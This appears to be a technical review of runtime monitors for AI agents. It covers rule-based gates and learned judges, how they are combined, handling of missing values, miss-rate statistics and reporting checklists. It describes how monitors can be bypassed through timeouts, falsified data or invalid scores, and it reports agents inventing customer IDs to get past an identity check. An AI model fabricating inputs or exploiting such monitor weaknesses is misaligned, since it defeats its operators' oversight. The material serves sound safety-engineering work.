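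There is only partial evidence that learned judges handle meaning better than explicit rules. The judge in Yu and colleagues' audit had the advantage of applying clauses that nobody had coded. Their rule-based gate, by contrast, can block actions the user wants. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it blocks payments to any account that the user has not named or paid before, which stops attackers but also stops the agent from paying a bill when the account number appears only in the bill. In another AgentDojo suite, the compiled rules lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by as much as 76 percentage points. A judge might recognize that the user wanted the bill paid, but it could also have trouble telling a planted instruction from a real bill, and the team didn't test a judge on these tasks.

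It is reasonable to think that learned scores suit harms that vary in degree. A rule against deleting more than 100 files allows 100 deletions and forbids 101, whereas a score can rise gradually and take account of what the files are. The studies covered here don't test this argument, because they all used labels that marked each case only as a violation or not.

None of the five studies calibrated its judge, so they don't test whether new cases need to resemble the calibration data. The best evidence that they do comes from earlier results. Hossain and colleagues' scorer improved after training on another team's records, and Fayyazi and colleagues' readout began to flag attacks only after they recalibrated it on similar tasks.

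The condition about undoing a miss also rests on argument, since no study measured the harm its misses would cause. Suppose an agent attempts 30 violations a month and the judge misses a third of them, as in VIGIL. Someone can move ten misfiled documents back, but the company may never recover the money from ten bank transfers. The airline tasks are closer to the transfers, because a single forbidden cancellation fails the task.

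## How should scores and checks be combined in one monitor?

A monitor that combines a learned score with a structural check can easily lose the main advantage of the check. Suppose the monitor multiplies the score by 0.8, adds 0.2 if the plan breaks a rule, and intervenes when the total exceeds 0.5. A plan that scores 0.2 and breaks a hard spending limit gets a total of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36, so the monitor lets it through. With these weights, any plan that scores below 0.375 can break the limit without triggering an intervention.

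A weighted average of the risk score and the rule's result makes sense when both are uncertain evidence about the same question. But exceeding the cap is itself the violation, however harmless the payment looks. Giving the rule a weight above 0.5 would stop every plan over the cap, but the score's weight would then be below 0.5, so the score could never trigger an intervention by itself.

A veto avoids this problem. The monitor stops the plan if the hard check fails, and uses the score only if the check passes. Adding a score this way can't create new misses, but it adds false blocks. If the check wrongly stops 1% of permitted plans and the score wrongly stops 5%, the two together wrongly stop between 5% and 6%. And if a faulty rule stops a permitted plan, a low risk score can't override it.

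### A score that chooses between blocking and asking

Hossain and colleagues chose a compromise. In their monitor, every violation that the rules or the argument inspector finds has a severity of low, medium, high or critical. The monitor applies the first line that fits in the following list.

| Line | Condition | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two or more critical violations | Block |
| 2 | One critical violation, and a score of at least 0.75 | Block |
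| 3 | One critical violation, and a score below 0.75 | Ask for confirmation |
| 4 | A high-severity violation | Ask for confirmation |
| 5 | A medium-severity violation | Ask for a revised plan |
| 6 | A score of at least 0.70 | Ask for confirmation |
| 7 | Anything else | Allow |

A low risk score can't weaken the monitor's response to two critical violations. If a plan breaks no rule, the monitor can't block it because of a high score, so a wrongly high score only leads to an unnecessary question for the user.

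On the 128 test plans, the rules alone led to the correct intervention, out of four, in 47 cases (36.7%). Adding the score raised this to 82 (64.1%) by moving 35 plans, all labeled "block", from confirmation to blocking. The score didn't increase the number of unsafe plans caught, so line 6 contributed nothing in this test.

Comparing the policy with and without the score may overstate the score's usefulness. Without the score, the policy asks for confirmation whenever a plan has exactly one critical violation. A fixed rule that always blocked such plans would also have moved the 35 plans from confirmation to blocking. That rule might have wrongly blocked some plans that needed only confirmation, but the paper doesn't compare it with the score, so it is unclear whether the score chooses better.

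The accuracy figure also conflicts with the paper's description of the errors. According to an appendix, the monitor handled every confirmation and revision case correctly, allowed six plans that it should have blocked, and flagged one safe plan. That makes seven errors, but an accuracy of 64.1% implies 46.

### Hard limits that a user can waive

Under line 3, a user can approve a plan that breaks a hard limit. The paper doesn't give the severity of the budget rule, but all nine over-budget plans in the test scored below 0.70. If the rule has high severity, or if it is critical and the plan has no other critical violation, the monitor would ask the user for confirmation, and a click would let the plan proceed. According to the paper's appendix, a critical violation triggers a block whatever the score, but this contradicts the policy.

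The monitor's memory of earlier turns has the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues connected the running total of costs to the confirmation step, so exceeding the budget through many small payments also triggers a confirmation question.

Requests for confirmation could be common. By the paper's counts, the monitor should have blocked 71 plans outright in the stress test. It blocked 30, asked for confirmation of 35 and allowed six. Volunteers in the approval-screen study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe actions, depending on the screen. At those rates, users would have approved about 8 to 19 of the 35 plans.

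The NEXUS team's formula for choosing thresholds also favors asking over blocking. It assigns a penalty of 1 to each block and 0.3 to each request for confirmation, regardless of which was correct, and adds a penalty for an unsafe plan only if the monitor allows it outright. By this formula, moving the 35 plans from confirmation to blocking made the monitor worse. A better formula would also penalize unsafe plans that users are likely to approve.

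Confirmation works well for limits that the user can change. If the company sets the cap, the manager shouldn't be able to waive it for a single payment in the dialog. Someone with the authority to raise the cap could do so in a separate, recorded step. RATION similarly distinguishes between the user's limits and the thresholds from earlier runs.

### Assigning each requirement to code or a judge

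A veto is only as reliable as the check behind it, so someone has to decide which requirements code can settle. Many requirements first have to be split into separate conditions. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. Code can settle a condition only if a fixed procedure can get the exact answer from stated facts, without interpreting anything.

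A small company can sort a dozen rules by hand. Rhodes, who works at the company Confidential Core AI, considers agents that must follow thousands of rules written by regulators, where the obvious shortcut is to have a language model sort them. If the model wrongly sends a matter of judgment to code, the system may certify compliance that nobody has assessed and miss violations. If it sends a simple comparison to a model judge, the unnecessary call costs money.

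Rhodes tested this with 832 conditions from the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a working credit agent, a synthetic set and two sets of easy cases. Four models from three companies labeled each condition "decidable" or "judgment". They produced about 22,000 labels, including those for reworded conditions and instructions. The models agreed almost perfectly on the easy cases (kappa 0.92–0.99) but much less on the legal text (0.20–0.50).

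| Model | Legal text: judgments sent to code | Legal text: checkable conditions sent to a judge | Agent rules: judgments sent to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the legal text and the least cautious on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name fields such as `customer_consent_logged`, even when the question is whether the customer gave explicit consent.

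These percentages are rough. The agent's rules contain only 24 matters of judgment, and 20 of those came from rules marked as needing both code and a judge. A language model also supplied the reference labels for the legal text. On 53 whole FINRA rules that a person labeled, all four models erred mainly in the same direction, sending 45–85% of the checkable rules to a judge. The claim that models err in opposite directions may therefore depend on how finely the rules are divided. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. A small reasoning model added later did even worse on the agent's rules, sending 92% of the judgments to code, but this is little evidence about the best current models.

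More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. A decision procedure with worked examples cut the share of contested EU AI Act conditions from 65% to 34%. Across all the legal text, the models newly agreed on 71 conditions, but their shared answer was right for only 58% of them, while always answering "decidable" would have been right for 75%.

### Testing a check before relying on it

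Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, which tests the check itself instead of trusting a model's label:

1. Several models label each condition. Those that all of them call decidable go first.
2. A model writes a check, consisting of named fields and a rule that code applies to them.
3. The procedure rejects a check that merely passes on a model's yes-or-no answer, or that relies on fields the agent can write.
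4. It changes the value of a field to see whether the verdict can change, and rewords the record to see whether the verdict stays the same.
5. A check that passes these tests replaces the judge for that condition. All other conditions go to a judge.

The restriction on fields would exclude the consent rule, because the agent itself fills in `customer_consent_logged`. A check on that field would only show what the agent had claimed.

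The models' unanimous vote alone assigned 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions to code, seven of them wrongly. COVER assigned only 20 to code, three wrongly. The share of code assignments that were correct hardly changed, from 83% to 85%, while the number of conditions that needed a judge rose from 32 to 53. Rhodes used 36 synthetic records for these tests, so the result may not carry over to real ones.

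COVER also can't detect when a check omits part of its requirement. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the check covered only one. Rhodes had earlier tried to approve checks based on how well they agreed with a reference judge. This identified checks that reproduced the judge's answers, but it didn't identify which conditions code could decide. For a hard limit, a person should still compare the code with the written requirement.

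### Where the learned error goes

A model still makes errors when it is combined with code, but the combination can make those errors easier to find or less harmful. In one common design, a model extracts the fields and code makes the decision. If the model reads "the usual supplier" as Harlow Paper when the manager meant someone else, the code will apply its rules correctly, but to the wrong supplier.

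Repeating the extraction may not reveal the error. Rhodes had a model read the fields for 20 conditions five times each, and the stability of its answers was no better than chance at distinguishing checkable conditions from matters of judgment. One field recorded whether the agent had given restructuring advice. The model gave the same answer every time, although filling in that field required making the entire judgment. An extracted amount is safer because code can compare it with the invoice.

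The learning can also happen before the monitor runs. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mined rules from a coding agent's finished runs, labeled by whether the agent succeeded. It started with 5,356 simple conditions, such as a high count of tool errors or repeated actions. A search program combined some of these into seven rules, any of which can fire at a given step.

The monitor keeps an evidence total that starts at 1, and it stops the agent when the total reaches 100. With the published settings, a step at which a rule fires multiplies the total by about 1.066, and a step at which no rule fires multiplies it by about 0.768. Starting from 1, the monitor needs 73 steps in a row with a rule firing to stop the agent, and one step without a firing cancels about four of them. These settings may suit an agent that struggles for hundreds of steps, but they would be far too slow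 to stop a single bad payment.

The team learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on another 120. The monitor stopped 29 of 98 failed runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. A random choice of 32 runs would have included about 26 failures and 6 successes, so the monitor's advantage is small and could be due to chance. The labels also record task failures, not safety violations. Any errors in learning end up in the rules. A person can read all seven rules and delete a bad one before deployment, but a bad rule that they miss will misfire whenever its conditions recur.

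In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) mined rules for detecting bad tool results, such as a negative price. Their program accepts a rule only if it held in every relevant example, but three examples can be enough to conclude that a number is always positive. In an audit on separate tasks, the rules caught 79.6% of planted faults that produced no error message and wrongly flagged 1.39% of sound results. Detection fell to 46% for kinds of faults that the mined rules didn't cover.

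Mined rules describe what has happened, which may differ from what is allowed. If every Harlow invoice so far has been below 90 dollars, one for 95 is unusual, but the company may still owe the money. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore attach a warning to the suspicious result, without ever blocking it, and list other tools the agent could try. Across four models and 80 workflows with planted faults, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In separate tests, the gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools. A false warning can still lead the agent to do something worse, and warnings harmed some runs without planted faults.

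In another arrangement, a scoring model gives the verdict, but code determines when it runs. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for robot arms controlled by general-purpose models. A fast model rates safety from camera images before the task and before each action. During a long action, code pauses the arm when it is about to open its gripper or pour something, so that the model can rate safety again. Each step goes ahead only if its safety score is above a threshold. Code could similarly send every proposed payment to a judge, so that the agent couldn't skip the review.

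The team tested the monitor on 92 simulated tasks, running each three times. The share of harmful runs fell from 11.2% to zero when GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, controlled the arm, and from 61.2% to 12.7% with the weaker GPT-6 Luna. Zhu and colleagues designed the tasks and judged the outcomes themselves. They also gave the controlling model a written safety policy and didn't test the gates without it, so the gates' contribution is unclear. In simulation, the first gate stopped only about half of the unsafe tasks, and the controlling model refused the others.

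Here, errors in the learned score can still affect the verdict, so a wrong score can let a harmful action through. The code can also fail to pause when it should. Only pouring and opening the gripper trigger the last review, so other dangers during a long action go unchecked.

### Missing values and failed monitors

Sometimes a check can't be completed, for example because the database with the day's total is down, an invoice doesn't state its currency, or a judge times out. The monitor should treat "unknown" as a separate result. If it substitutes a number, like Ray's 0.5 for unreadable replies, the outcome depends on where the threshold is set.

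Hard checks are simple to combine even when some results are unknown. One failure is enough to block the action, and the action may proceed only if every hard check has passed. For example, if the day's total is unavailable, the monitor can still block a 250-dollar payment, because that payment alone exceeds the 200-dollar daily cap. It can't approve a 40-dollar payment until it has the total.

COVER sends a condition to a judge if a field is missing or the check crashes. Rhodes writes that a broken check therefore never causes a missed violation, but this assumes that the judge is right. For example, if the day's spending total is missing, the judge can't determine whether a payment fits under the daily cap either. The monitor should hold the payment and try to get the total. If it has to ask a person, it is better to ask for the total than to ask whether to continue.

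A monitor fails closed if it stops the action when it can't decide, and fails open if it allows the action. Failing closed is sensible for a payment, which can usually wait an hour and may be impossible to recover. If the monitor failed open, anyone who could make it time out, perhaps with a very long document, could bypass it. The assistant can still read invoices during an outage, since reading them spends nothing. Stopping a robot arm while it holds a hot pan over someone's hand may be dangerous, so the designer has to choose a safe fallback in advance.

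Small details of the code can determine whether a monitor allows or rejects an action when its score is invalid. Many programming languages represent the result of an invalid calculation as "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. LEASH allows an action only if its score is above the threshold, so it rejects an action with an invalid score. Under the published policy of Hossain and colleagues, a plan with one critical violation, no other violations and an invalid score would match neither line 2 nor line 3, so it would reach the last line and the monitor would allow it. The released code may prevent this, but a policy is safer if it allows an action only when every check returns a valid result.

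### A decision table for the supplier payment

For the company's assistant, the monitor could go down this table and apply the first row that fits.

| Condition | What decides | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The amount, plus any known spending and reservations for the day, exceeds 200 dollars | Code | Block, and tell the assistant why |
| The amount, the date or the day's total is missing | Code | Hold the payment and get the missing value |
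| The company has already paid this invoice | Code | Block |
| The amount matches no unpaid invoice from this supplier | Code | Ask the assistant for a revised plan |
| More than one supplier fits the request | A model interprets the phrase, and code counts the matches | Ask the manager which one |
| The risk score is above the threshold or missing | A learned model | Ask the manager, and show the reason |
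| None of the above | Code | Reserve the money, allow the payment and record it |

With 150 dollars already spent, the monitor stops the 80-dollar payment to Harlow Paper at the first row of the table, despite its low risk score of 0.15. A 40-dollar payment that matches an unpaid Harlow invoice reaches the question to the manager about suppliers. When the manager answers, the monitor should start again from the top of the table. If another agent has spent 30 dollars in the meantime, the payment would bring the total to 220 dollars, so the monitor stops it under the cap even though the manager has confirmed the supplier.

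## How can one measure the violations a monitor misses?

To calculate a monitor's miss rate, a team needs violations that it knows about from some source other than the monitor. When a monitor stops a permitted payment, someone usually notices, because the supplier doesn't get paid and the manager asks why. But when it misses a violation, the log shows an allowed action, just as it would for a harmless one, and the list of alerts doesn't show how many violations were missed.

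A test can easily hide a monitor's misses by accident if it relies on the monitor's own output to identify violations. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested a gate made by their own company, Pheo. The gate sorts an agent's commands into classes and never lets the most dangerous classes run unattended. An agent followed the instructions of 53 skills, and with 23 of them it tried a command from one of these classes. The gate stopped it every time. But the gate's own output determined each command's class, so a dangerous command that the gate misclassified as ordinary would not have counted among the 23. The result shows that the gate applies its rule consistently, but it provides little evidence about how many dangerous commands the gate misses.

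### Four sources of known violations

Most of the tests described so far use planted cases, which are violations that a team writes or generates for the test. Planting gives clear labels and as many examples of a rare violation as the team wants. But it leaves out violations the team didn't think of, and the cases may resemble the rules too closely. It also can't show how often each violation happens in real use.

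An audit of allowed actions can find violations that nobody anticipated, but it takes a lot of reading. Suppose the company's monitor stops 100 of the 10,000 calls in a month, and 80 of those are real violations. An auditor then reads 300 of the 9,900 allowed calls, chosen at random, and finds no violations. At 95% confidence, the allowed calls could still contain as many as about 97 violations, which would mean the monitor missed 97 out of 177, or more than half. The auditor would have to read about 2,800 calls without finding a violation to lower that limit to nine, a miss rate of about 10%.

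The expert check in ScopeBench had the same limitation. The expert reviewed a sample of 50 of the 882 cleared runs and found no violations, but about 50 of the 882 could still contain one.

Auditors find more misses per hour if they concentrate on calls that scored just below the threshold, but they overlook violations with low scores, such as the 80-dollar Harlow payment that scored 0.15. A better plan is to read every call that scored above, say, 0.3 and a random one in 50 of the rest. To estimate the total, the auditor then counts each violation found in the random sample as about 50.

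An outcome check compares the end result with what should have happened. The company could add up the payments on its bank statement every evening, and any day with a total above 200 dollars would contain at least one miss. This would work even if the monitor's own total was wrong. But some violations don't affect the end result. The assistant might read a confidential file, or skip a required confirmation and still pay the right bill.

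Outcome checks also often can't identify which step broke the rule. Ray recorded every call in some of his AgentDojo runs, but the benchmark checks only whether the attack succeeded by the end. He did not apply that result to individual calls, because harmless calls in a successful attack would then have counted as violations.

Incident reports describe real violations, including kinds that no test covered. However, they include only violations that somebody noticed and chose to report, and they don't record how many actions went well. They are therefore more useful for creating new planted cases than for estimating a rate.

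### An audit needs its own evidence

An auditor who relies on the same information as the monitor will tend to repeat its mistakes. If the payment tool logs euros as dollars, an auditor who adds up the tool's log will get the same wrong total as the monitor, but checking the bank statement would reveal the error.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) used a simulated electricity grid with many solar installations to measure how much shared evidence can matter. An agent asks to let some installations export more power, and a gate must refuse if this would push the voltage above a limit anywhere on the grid. The standard gate predicts the voltage from the same measurements and records the agent uses. A separate program uses the true state of the simulated grid to determine whether each request is safe.

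With correct data, the standard gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. With falsified readings from the solar installations, it approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests, even though it tested for bad data. Asking the installations for new readings hardly helped, because they returned the same false values. An auditor with the same readings and grid model would have agreed with every approval and reported a miss rate of zero.

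Xia then built a gate that also reads up to four electricity meters unaffected by the falsification. It recalculates the voltage from these readings and tries out part of the request before approving the rest. This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests but rejected 22% of safe ones. The test was deliberately hard, since every safe request was within 1% of the limit. Falsified data tailored to the new gate raised its miss rate to 20%, even after a fix.

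How the gate used the new evidence also mattered. When the four meter readings could overrule the standard estimate, the gate approved 8% of unsafe requests. In another version, the readings were only extra inputs to the estimate, the false readings outweighed them, and the gate approved 32%. Both versions were set to reject about the same share of safe requests.

The same problem can arise when one language model audits another. Ray found that judge models from seven companies agreed with each other more than with the benchmark's labels. The labels depend on who gave an instruction, which the judges weren't told, so he doesn't conclude that the judges were wrong. But their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they may all make the same mistakes.

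### Miss rates by type of violation

If a monitor catches all 190 duplicate invoices in a test but none of the ten over-budget payments, its overall miss rate is 5%. That figure would badly mislead a company that mainly worries about its budget. Xia's results show how much the miss rate can vary with the cause of the problem.

| What was wrong with the evidence | Unsafe requests | Missed by standard gate | Missed by gate with independent meters |
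|---|---|---|---|
| False readings from all solar installations | 147 | 95% | 3% |
| False readings from the requesting group only | 98 | 39% | 3% |
| Installation recorded on the wrong one of three phases | 98 | 42% | 12% |
| Wrong data about a power line | 95 | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong record of an inverter's settings | 73 | 12% | 3% |
| Wrong position of a voltage regulator | 78 | 14% | 1% |
| Capacitor recorded as off | 47 | 0% | 0% |
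| Switches recorded in the wrong position | 32 | 0% | 0% |

Pooling the rows gives the standard gate a miss rate of about 39%, but that figure depends on the number of cases of each type. The zero miss rates should also be read alongside the false-block rate. When the switch records were wrong, the standard gate caught every unsafe request because it rejected every request, including the safe ones.

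The third row shows that evidence can be independent of one error but not of another. The phase labels for the meters and the solar installations come from the same records, so a mistake in those records can affect both.

The way results are averaged can affect a measured detection rate as much as the monitor does. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands using eight techniques that didn't change their effect, and tested whether their gate still recognized the danger. The gate caught 75% of the 59 cases, but 35 of those cases came from the two easiest techniques. Weighting each technique equally lowered the rate to 52%. Neither average shows that the gate missed all three cases that spread the action over several commands.

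### How many violations does a test need?

Suppose a monitor catches all *n* violations in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Violations tested, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
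|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

For more than about 30 cases, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The first row applies to the rules of Hossain and colleagues, which caught all nine over-budget plans. A monitor that misses more than a quarter of such plans could still produce that result.

The upper limit differs from both the best estimate of the miss rate and the chance of missing the next violation. Taneja and Weber illustrate this with a similar rule, which lets an agent act without review after ten approvals in a row. Ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, but if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is 1 in 12, or about 8%. They argue that ten approvals are too few, although their own product still uses that number by default.

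If a monitor misses some violations in a test, its true miss rate could be lower or higher than the measured rate. Li and colleagues' monitor missed 3 of 72 violations, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12%.

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but many tests reuse the same few situations. In one of Xia's experiments, three Claude models made their own decisions about unsafe requests, and none of the 174 decisions caused a violation. Xia gives an upper limit of 2.1% for the violation rate, using a slightly stricter formula than the one above. But the 174 decisions came from 29 requests, each tested with two versions of the false data and three models. If the outcome depended entirely on the request, the sample size would be 29, and the same formula would give a limit of about 12%. The right limit is probably between the two.

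Human approvals are also hard to interpret, because a reviewer who rejects the agent's bad proposals is partly responsible for how good the approved ones look. Taneja and Weber point out that such a record can't show how often the agent would fail once the reviewer stops checking, and they know of no way to work this out from the record alone.

### Small miss rates add up

A miss rate that sounds low for a single action can be high for a long task. Suppose 2% of an agent's steps are violations and the monitor misses 10% of them. Then 0.2% of steps are missed violations, and the chance of at least one in an episode of 100 steps is

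1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%.

This assumes that a miss at one step doesn't make a miss at another more or less likely. Real misses often cluster, since an agent that has misread a request may repeat the same violation many times. If misses still averaged 0.2 per episode but always came in groups of ten, they would affect only 2% of episodes. Whatever the pattern, the chance of at least one miss in an episode can't exceed 100 × 0.002, or 20%.

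In the independent case, the monitor's miss rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% to bring the chance of an episode with a miss below 1%. A test would need about 600 violations with no misses to show this. Even then, an agent that did ten such tasks a day would probably have an episode with a miss within a few weeks.

### Using known violations to choose a threshold

A monitor that produces a score has a different miss rate and false-block rate at each threshold. Plotting one rate against the other across all thresholds gives the monitor's trade-off curve, a version of the ROC curve. At one end of the curve the monitor blocks everything, and at the other it allows everything.

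Ray compared judges by AUC, which summarizes the whole curve in one number, but an operator uses only one point on the curve. Three of Ray's judges had an AUC of about 0.81, yet their curves differed visibly in the region with few false blocks. That region matters most to someone who wants the agent to finish its work.

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. In Ray's version, it works as follows:

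1. Collect *n* known violations and have the judge score them.
2. Put the scores in order, from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target miss rate and round down to get a whole number, *k*.
4. Use the *k*th lowest score as the threshold, and block every action that scores at least that much. If *k* is 0, block everything.

With 39 violations and a target of 10%, *k* is 4, so the fourth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If the next violation comes from the same source as the first 39, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 40 positions among theirs. The monitor misses the violation only if its score lands in one of the four positions below the threshold, and the probability of that is 4/40, or 10%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the monitor blocks scores equal to the threshold. This holds however good or bad the judge is, but a bad judge will produce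 many false blocks.

Ray first tried this on his curated set of 60 tool calls. The table shows averages over 400 random splits of the set into calibration and test cases.

| Target miss rate | 3-billion-parameter judge: misses | False blocks | 7-billion-parameter judge: misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% | 6.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% | 10.0% | 3% |
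| 30% | 14.6% | 9% | 11.0% | 3% |

Both judges met every target, but at 10% only the larger one left the agent able to do much.

Ray tested all 23 judges on the harder AgentDojo instructions, using half of the 35 violations for calibration and half for testing. The calibration half contains 17 or 18 violations, so for a 5% target, *k* is 18 × 0.05 or 19 × 0.05, which rounds down to 0. Every judge therefore had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to, because the method needs at least 19 calibration violations to select any other threshold for this target.

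At a 10% target, *k* is 1, so the single violation with the lowest score sets the threshold. With that threshold, the judge that Ray studied most closely, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions (95% interval 66–90%). At a 20% target it missed 14% of violations, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 26%.

Ray tried four target miss rates with each judge, for a total of 92 combinations. In 24 of them the judge blocked everything, and in 42 the measured miss rate met the target but the uncertainty was too large to confirm it. Only 26 clearly met the target. These results are better evidence about the number of violations needed than about the judges. Comparing two judges would take even more data. Ray estimates that detecting a 0.05 difference in AUC would take 269 to 1,977 test items, depending on the judges,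 and he had 132.

Even with enough data, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from one particular set may have a higher miss rate. The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble those in the calibration set, so a monitor calibrated on planted instructions has no guaranteed miss rate for overspending. Anyone who can alter what a judge reads may also be able to raise its miss rate above the calibrated level.

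A limit on misses per episode requires far more data. To keep the chance of a miss in 100 steps below 5%, Ray's basic method divides the target by 100, and the resulting target of 0.05% per step requires at least 1,999 known violations. He also describes a version that avoids the division by calibrating on whole episodes. It could work with as few as 19 episodes, but they would have to resemble future episodes in their entirety.

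### Why replaying logs is not enough

An easy way to test a new gate is to count the calls it would have stopped in the logs of an agent that ran without one. This works for judging individual calls but not for predicting what happens when the gate is live, because a block changes what the agent does next and the old logs contain no responses to blocks. If the monitor stops the 80-dollar payment to Harlow Paper, the assistant might give up, ask the manager or try again with two payments of 40 dollars.

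Ray proves that one can't answer the question from logs in general. He constructs two systems that produce identical logs and judge scores when run without a gate. After a block, the agent in the first system proposes no more violations, while the agent in the second may propose a new one. Preventing every violation requires more false blocks in the second system, but no analysis of the logs can distinguish the two.

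The alternative is to run the same tasks with and without the gate. Ray did this for 389 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo.

| Judge used by the gate | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 34 | 5 |
| 7 billion parameters, intervening less often | 29 | 22 |

The first gate clearly reduced attacks. The second gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Replaying the logs could have revealed at most the 29 prevented attacks, because a replay can only remove attacks.

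Some of the attacks in the last column may come from ordinary variation between runs, although Ray treats them as proof that blocking makes the agent take a different path. On the same 389 combinations, 45 attacks succeeded in one set of runs without a gate and 38 in another, so at least seven outcomes changed without a gate. Running each task twice without the gate and comparing the results would show how many of the attacks in the last column to expect by chance.

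Results on fixed test items also didn't carry over well to live runs. Ray put Gemma 2 in the gate at three high thresholds and tested it on two groups of tasks. None of the thresholds significantly reduced successful attacks. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls and cut successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task success fell from 41% to 33%.

### False blocks and finished work

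Counting false blocks is harder than it seems. Someone has to deal with each block, but whether it is false depends on the operator's policy, so Taneja and Weber refuse to give a single false-positive rate. Their gate interrupted the agent 170 times over the 53 skills, or 3.2 times per skill. An operator who wants to review every command would want all of these interruptions. One who allows ordinary shell commands to run unattended would find 145 of them unnecessary, leaving 25, or about 0.5 per skill.

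The gate behaved identically in both cases, so a published rate would mostly reflect whichever policy its makers had in mind. The policy also affects misses. Taneja and Weber found 705 skills that four malware checks had rated clean, but whose instructions include actions that many operators forbid, mostly downloading a program and running it immediately. These are not missed malware, as far as their audit of 100 skills could tell, but they would be misses for a monitor that is supposed to enforce such a ban. (One publisher accounts for 506 of the 705, and the audit found that about 8% of the detections were wrong.)

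False-block rates are still useful if they are reported with the policy they were measured against. Once an operator has written down a policy, anyone can count how many permitted actions the monitor stopped.

A low miss rate and a low false-block rate don't show whether the agent still gets its work done. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues recommend the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation. This rate stayed low in the experiment they report, even though the monitor blocked most unsafe actions. Agents often failed because they invented customer IDs to get past an identity check, then kept inventing new ones when the monitor blocked them.

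That experiment used two open models on customer-service tasks, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest rating for certainty. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, since the checks used by Kamath and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues raised task success. But a monitor can have an excellent detection rate even when the agent is stuck in a loop and achieves nothing.

A gate can lower task success even when there are no successful attacks to prevent. In Ray's 560 runs on office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge still blocked 85% of calls, and task success fell from 26% to 16%.

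### What to report

Ray proposes that reports on monitors cover, at a minimum, the policy and the facts that the monitor relies on, the operating point, the effect of blocking on the agent, and the basis for any guarantee. The checklist below adds the source and number of the violations, the results by type, the effect on finished work, and the delay. It includes the delay because Dantas and colleagues found no reported figure for it for five of the six runtime systems they compared. The entries for the company's payment monitor are invented.

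| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The policy | At most 200 dollars per calendar day, and refunds don't restore the allowance |
| The facts that the monitor trusts | The date and the day's total, both from the bank |
| Who supplied the violations | Two people who had not read the rules wrote 360 separate cases |
| An independent check | A daily comparison with the bank statement |
| Misses by type, with the range | Over budget: 0 of 300, at most 1%. Wrong supplier: 6 of 60, between 4% and 21% |
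| False blocks under the stated policy | The monitor blocked 1% of permitted payments and asked the manager about another 4% |
| How the team chose the threshold | Calibrated on 100 other wrong-supplier cases for a 10% miss target |
| Chance of a miss over a realistic period | Calculated for a month of payments, with the independence assumption stated |
| Live results | The same 400 tasks, once with the monitor and twice without |
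| Safe success rate | 88% with the monitor and 81% without |
| Inputs that are missing, wrong or altered | Results for each, separate from the main test |
| Delay | Median and slowest 5% of decisions |
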